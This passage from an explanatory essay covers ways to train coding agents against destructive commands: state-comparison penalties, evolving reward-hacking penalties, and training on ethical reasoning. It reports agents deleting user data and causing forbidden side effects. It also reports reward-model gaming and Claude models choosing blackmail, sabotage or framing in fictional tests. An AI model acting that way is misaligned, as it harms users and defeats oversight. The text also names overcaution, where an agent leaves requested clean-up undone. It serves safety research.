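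The developer's program finds h by recording the names and contents of the files before the agent works and comparing them with the files afterwards. Someone still has to specify which changes the user wanted, because a wanted change, such as clearing `build`, also shows up in the comparison.

Checking the state can reveal many failures that checking the agent's answers misses. *Learning What to Change* (2026) describes a reward for agents that help students and keep records of their progress. Before training, the agent's answers passed a content check in 169 of 180 trials, but the records were in the right state after only 92. In 84 trials, the agent had caused a forbidden side effect. The same action could be right or wrong depending on the starting state. For example, the agent needed to log a piece of work after a new submission, but logging it created a duplicate if the log already contained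 it. The reward therefore depends on the starting state, the actions and the final state.

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses state comparison to test coding agents. Each run starts in a fresh, isolated project, and the benchmark records the agent's commands and the resulting changes. Some of the 716 tasks offer both safe and risky ways to meet a reasonable request, such as a targeted database change or a full reset. A run counts as a violation if the state shows harm or if a command matches a harmful pattern written for that task. Even the best of 13 models had a harmful violation rate above 54%. The patterns can miss equivalent commands, but the state check may still catch their effects.

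The comparison has to cover everything the command can change. In a case from *V³AST-Bench* (2026), an agent tested a suspicious program on copies of files in a temporary folder. The program could still write to the real project, where it left ten junk files. A check of only the files the user had asked the agent to rename would have passed, because their names and order were right.

Remote systems are harder to copy. *Planarian* (2026), a system for undoing agents' mistakes, treats local and remote state as one problem. *Belayer* (2026), which saves the state of training runs so that they can resume after a failure, covers the files and running programs inside the isolated environment, but its guarantee excludes remote services that the agent can write to. A penalty based only on local files would have missed the loss of a production database such as Bruno Lemos's.

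*RLVP* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that penalties on harm can work alongside a reward for the result. It trained agents on simulated system administration and customer service, with rules that did not affect whether the task succeeded. Adding a penalty for breaking these rules brought violations close to zero and kept task success high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not simply become passive.

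The same project tested the method with real shell commands, where the environment can flag destructive actions such as `rm -rf` or dropping a database. Such a flag covers other commands with the same effect only if it detects missing files rather than the text `rm -rf`.

### Which tokens to blame

Comparing the state before and after a run gives one score for what may be dozens of commands, and reinforcement learning often applies that score to every token. If the agent listed the folder, cleared `build` correctly and then deleted `data`, all three steps become less likely. Over many runs, the updates to steps that are equally common in good and bad runs tend to cancel out, but this takes a lot of data.

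Comparing the state after every command identifies the one that removed `data`, so the developer can put the mask over that command alone. `rm -rf build` then goes unpenalised even if it appears in the same run. The penalty is still token-level, but an observed result determines where it applies. *TreeFlex* (2026), a method for training search and coding agents, similarly applies its failure penalty only to the tokens of the failed action.

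The mistake isn't always in the command that causes the loss. In the `$HOME` cases, penalising only the deletion would punish the second step for an error in the first. Penalising both steps would avoid this, but only if the developer can trace the loss to its cause.

### Commands the agent never tries

A penalty based on sampled runs doesn't directly train the agent on commands it doesn't try. Suppose an equivalent command appears in one run in 1,000, and training compares groups of eight runs on the same task. About 99.2% of groups will not contain it. If no run in one of those groups destroys anything, all eight get the same harm score, and the penalty has no effect.

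*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves more generally that the expected gradient for any prompt is close to zero when the reward hardly varies between the model's outputs. If one run in 1,000 loses a point and the rest score the same, the reward's standard deviation is only about 0.03.

This matters less if the rare command stays rare. If penalising `-rf` makes an uncommon equivalent more likely, that command will start to appear in the samples and incur the same penalty. A fixed penalty on `-rf` would miss the equivalent however common it became. But an agent may behave differently with real users than in training, and a command that never came up in training may be common in some users' projects. Developers can add tasks that provoke other kinds of deletion, but they have to think of those kinds in advance.

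### Penalties written in words

A judge, usually another language model, can penalise a behaviour that is described in words. The description "deletes files the user did not ask to remove" covers every spelling of such a command, provided the judge recognises what the command does. To recognise this, the judge may need to see the change in state as well as the command.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with checklists covering the choice of tool, its arguments, the final reply and helpfulness. GPT-5.1 wrote a checklist for each task. Programs checked nearly every item, and a language model judged only whether a reply was a refusal. For Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety tests fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, while accuracy on a function-calling benchmark fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The risk score fell less for GLM-4.7-Flash, from 37.1% to 28.2%. Each task's checklist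 was fixed, and an item that names one forbidden tool would miss another tool with the same effect.

Dynalize updates its list during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, designed it for a problem in reinforcement learning, where a reward model may give high scores to habits that don't improve the response. The model in training then adopts those habits. Dynalize changes the reward to

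r = r_RM − 0.5 · Σⱼ hⱼ

where r_RM is the reward model's score, and hⱼ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour that penalty j describes. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one new penalty, provided that no existing one covers the same behaviour. A smaller model then checks every response against the whole list. If none of the responses sampled in a step triggers a penalty, Dynalize removes it.

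Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and short stories. They compared Dynalize with training on the reward model alone, averaging the scores of versions saved between steps 150 and 200:

| Test | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval, counselling (1 to 6) | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| EQ-Bench, creative writing (0 to 100) | 56.0 | 60.8 |

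Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while these test scores eventually fell. The model that proposed the penalties also graded both tests, which could have biased the results, but two other graders found gaps at least as large on MindEval.

The habit of opening counselling replies with "Okay" shows how specific the penalties had to be. With the reward model alone, the share of replies that began this way grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until step 47, when a penalty on conversational filler was added that gave "Okay, so" as one of its examples. The five penalties already on the list, including ones on long restatements and overcomplicated questions, had not stopped the habit.

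The new penalty did reduce "Okay", but another filler may have partly replaced it. In one published comparison, the reply from the model trained with the reward model alone begins "Okay", and the Dynalize reply begins "Got it." One example can't show how common this was. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that targeted the habits on the list. Training against the retrained reward model still produced bad habits, but mostly different ones.

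Dynalize worked on text but may not work as well on commands. Its proposer can only find behaviour that appears in the sampled responses, and judging every response takes extra computing time. Removing inactive penalties is also riskier for deletions than for style. During the story training, Dynalize added a penalty on excessive length at step 25 and had to add it again at step 45. A developer would probably want to keep a penalty on data loss permanently, even after many runs without data loss.

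### Teaching the safe action and the reasons for it

Training can also show the agent what to do instead. Kovalenko and Redchych made few gains by penalising bad calls, but had more success on some office tasks with examples of the right behaviour. They replaced a tenth of the office training tasks with ones in which the necessary tool was missing and the agent had to say so. When a user then asked for a reply to someone who had never written, the agent handled the request correctly 58% of the time, up from 19%. But in the unfamiliar shop, irreversible calls without approval rose from 24 to 42, and they also rose there with the other examples of declining.

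Training examples may generalise better if they include reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional tests in which Anthropic's Claude models could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in an average of 22% of these tests.

They first trained it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses under an instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still acted well in these responses, but now explained its choice more often. With the best version of the instruction, the rate fell to about 3%.

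Examples much less similar to the test worked at least as well. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, so the assistant had no tools to misuse and no temptation of its own. Three million tokens of these conversations improved test results as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in a broader automated audit. Training on test-like scenarios had improved the test scores but not the audit results, which made the test less useful as a warning.

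The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Skipping this step raised the rate of unethical choices to 19%. Rewriting may have improved the responses in several ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

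For the tidying agent, the equivalent of the test-like data would be many examples in which it declines to write `rm -rf data`. The equivalent of the advice data might be conversations in which a user wonders whether a folder is safe to delete, and the assistant explains why they should look inside and check for backups first. If the result carries over, training on the advice-like set should protect the records from more kinds of command.

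The benefits of training on reasons may not carry over fully, because the tests by Kutasov and colleagues involve deliberate choices, whereas many reported deletions were accidents. An agent can understand why users' files matter and still get the value of `$HOME` wrong. Training on reasons could make an agent check more often, but the experiments didn't measure that. They also mainly used two classes of Claude model.

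### An experiment on equivalent commands

An experiment could compare these approaches with an ordinary token-level penalty. It should begin with an agent that often makes the mistake, because a penalty can't improve much on an agent that already behaves well. One copy of the agent trains with a penalty on `rf` in `rm -rf data` and on examples of good behaviour. The control trains on the same good examples for the same number of steps, without the penalty. Other copies could use the loss over a set of options or a penalty for losing records.

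The tester keeps several kinds of equivalent out of all the training data:

- the same options in another form from the manual page, such as `--recursive --force`
- the same command with the folder's path written differently
- a different program that deletes files
- a script or a project's own clean-up tool that removes the folder as one of its steps

Free runs show which of these the agent prefers. To test the others, the tester can give the project a written convention, such as using long option names, or measure the probability that the model assigns to each command at the same point. The probabilities help detect small changes, but the tester still needs runs in which the agent can inspect the folder or ask a question.

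Every run should start in a fresh copy with real contents in `data`. After each command, the test program checks for changes in every location the agent can modify, and it counts a run as harmful if any records are lost. It also records which command caused the loss, which gives an effect rate for each kind of equivalent command.

Harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones need just as many runs. In some, the user asks the agent to clear `build`. In others, `data` is a cache that the user has explicitly asked to delete, so the penalised string is the right command. *AgentBoundary* (2026) applies a similar principle across 2,787 families of related tasks, which test whether agents finish authorised work and avoid hidden harm. No agent tested was consistently good at both.

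It is also useful to test the agent on unrelated tasks, because an agent that can't do anything will appear safe. When Loye and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with DPO, its average risk score fell to 11.8%, less than half the score it got with their own method. But its function-calling accuracy was 0.2%, because its output had broken down.

The results could support quite different predictions:

| Result compared with the control | Likely explanation | Prediction for real use |
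|---|---|---|
| `-rf` is rarer, but records are lost as often | String aversion | Users lose data about as often, through other commands |
| Losses fall for other `rm` options, but not for other programs | The penalty spreads through shared tokens or similar contexts | Losses continue wherever the agent uses another program |
| Losses fall for every kind of command, and `build` is still cleared on request | Action avoidance | Losses also fall for many commands outside the test |
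| Losses fall for every kind of command, but `build` is often left alone | Avoidance has spread to harmless actions | Users get less of the clean-up they ask for |
| No difference, but both lose fewer records than the starting model | The good examples or extra training did the work | Removing the penalty would change little |
| Losses fall, and unrelated tasks fail more often | The agent has lost ability | The apparent safety disappears if later training restores the ability |

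### How many runs are enough

A test with no deletions doesn't prove that the deletion rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no deletions in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −log 0.05 is 2.996. Zero deletions in 200 runs therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 1.5% on the deletion rate. If the tester divides those runs equally among five kinds of command, each has 40 runs and an upper bound of about 7%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a deletion.

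Comparing two high rates also takes many runs. In the earlier invented test, string aversion reduced the effect rate from 60% to 57%. With 200 runs for each model, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 10 percentage points, so the test couldn't distinguish it from no change. A margin of 3 points would take about 2,070 runs for each model. A fall from 60% to 2% would be obvious with far fewer runs.

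These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one tidying task 30,000 times gives little evidence about other projects, so the tester should vary the folders, requests and tools. More runs of the same model also can't show how much the result depends on chance during training. In the shop experiment, two NPO models trained with different random seeds made 16 and 53 unapproved calls. The tester should therefore train several models separately for each method, including the control.
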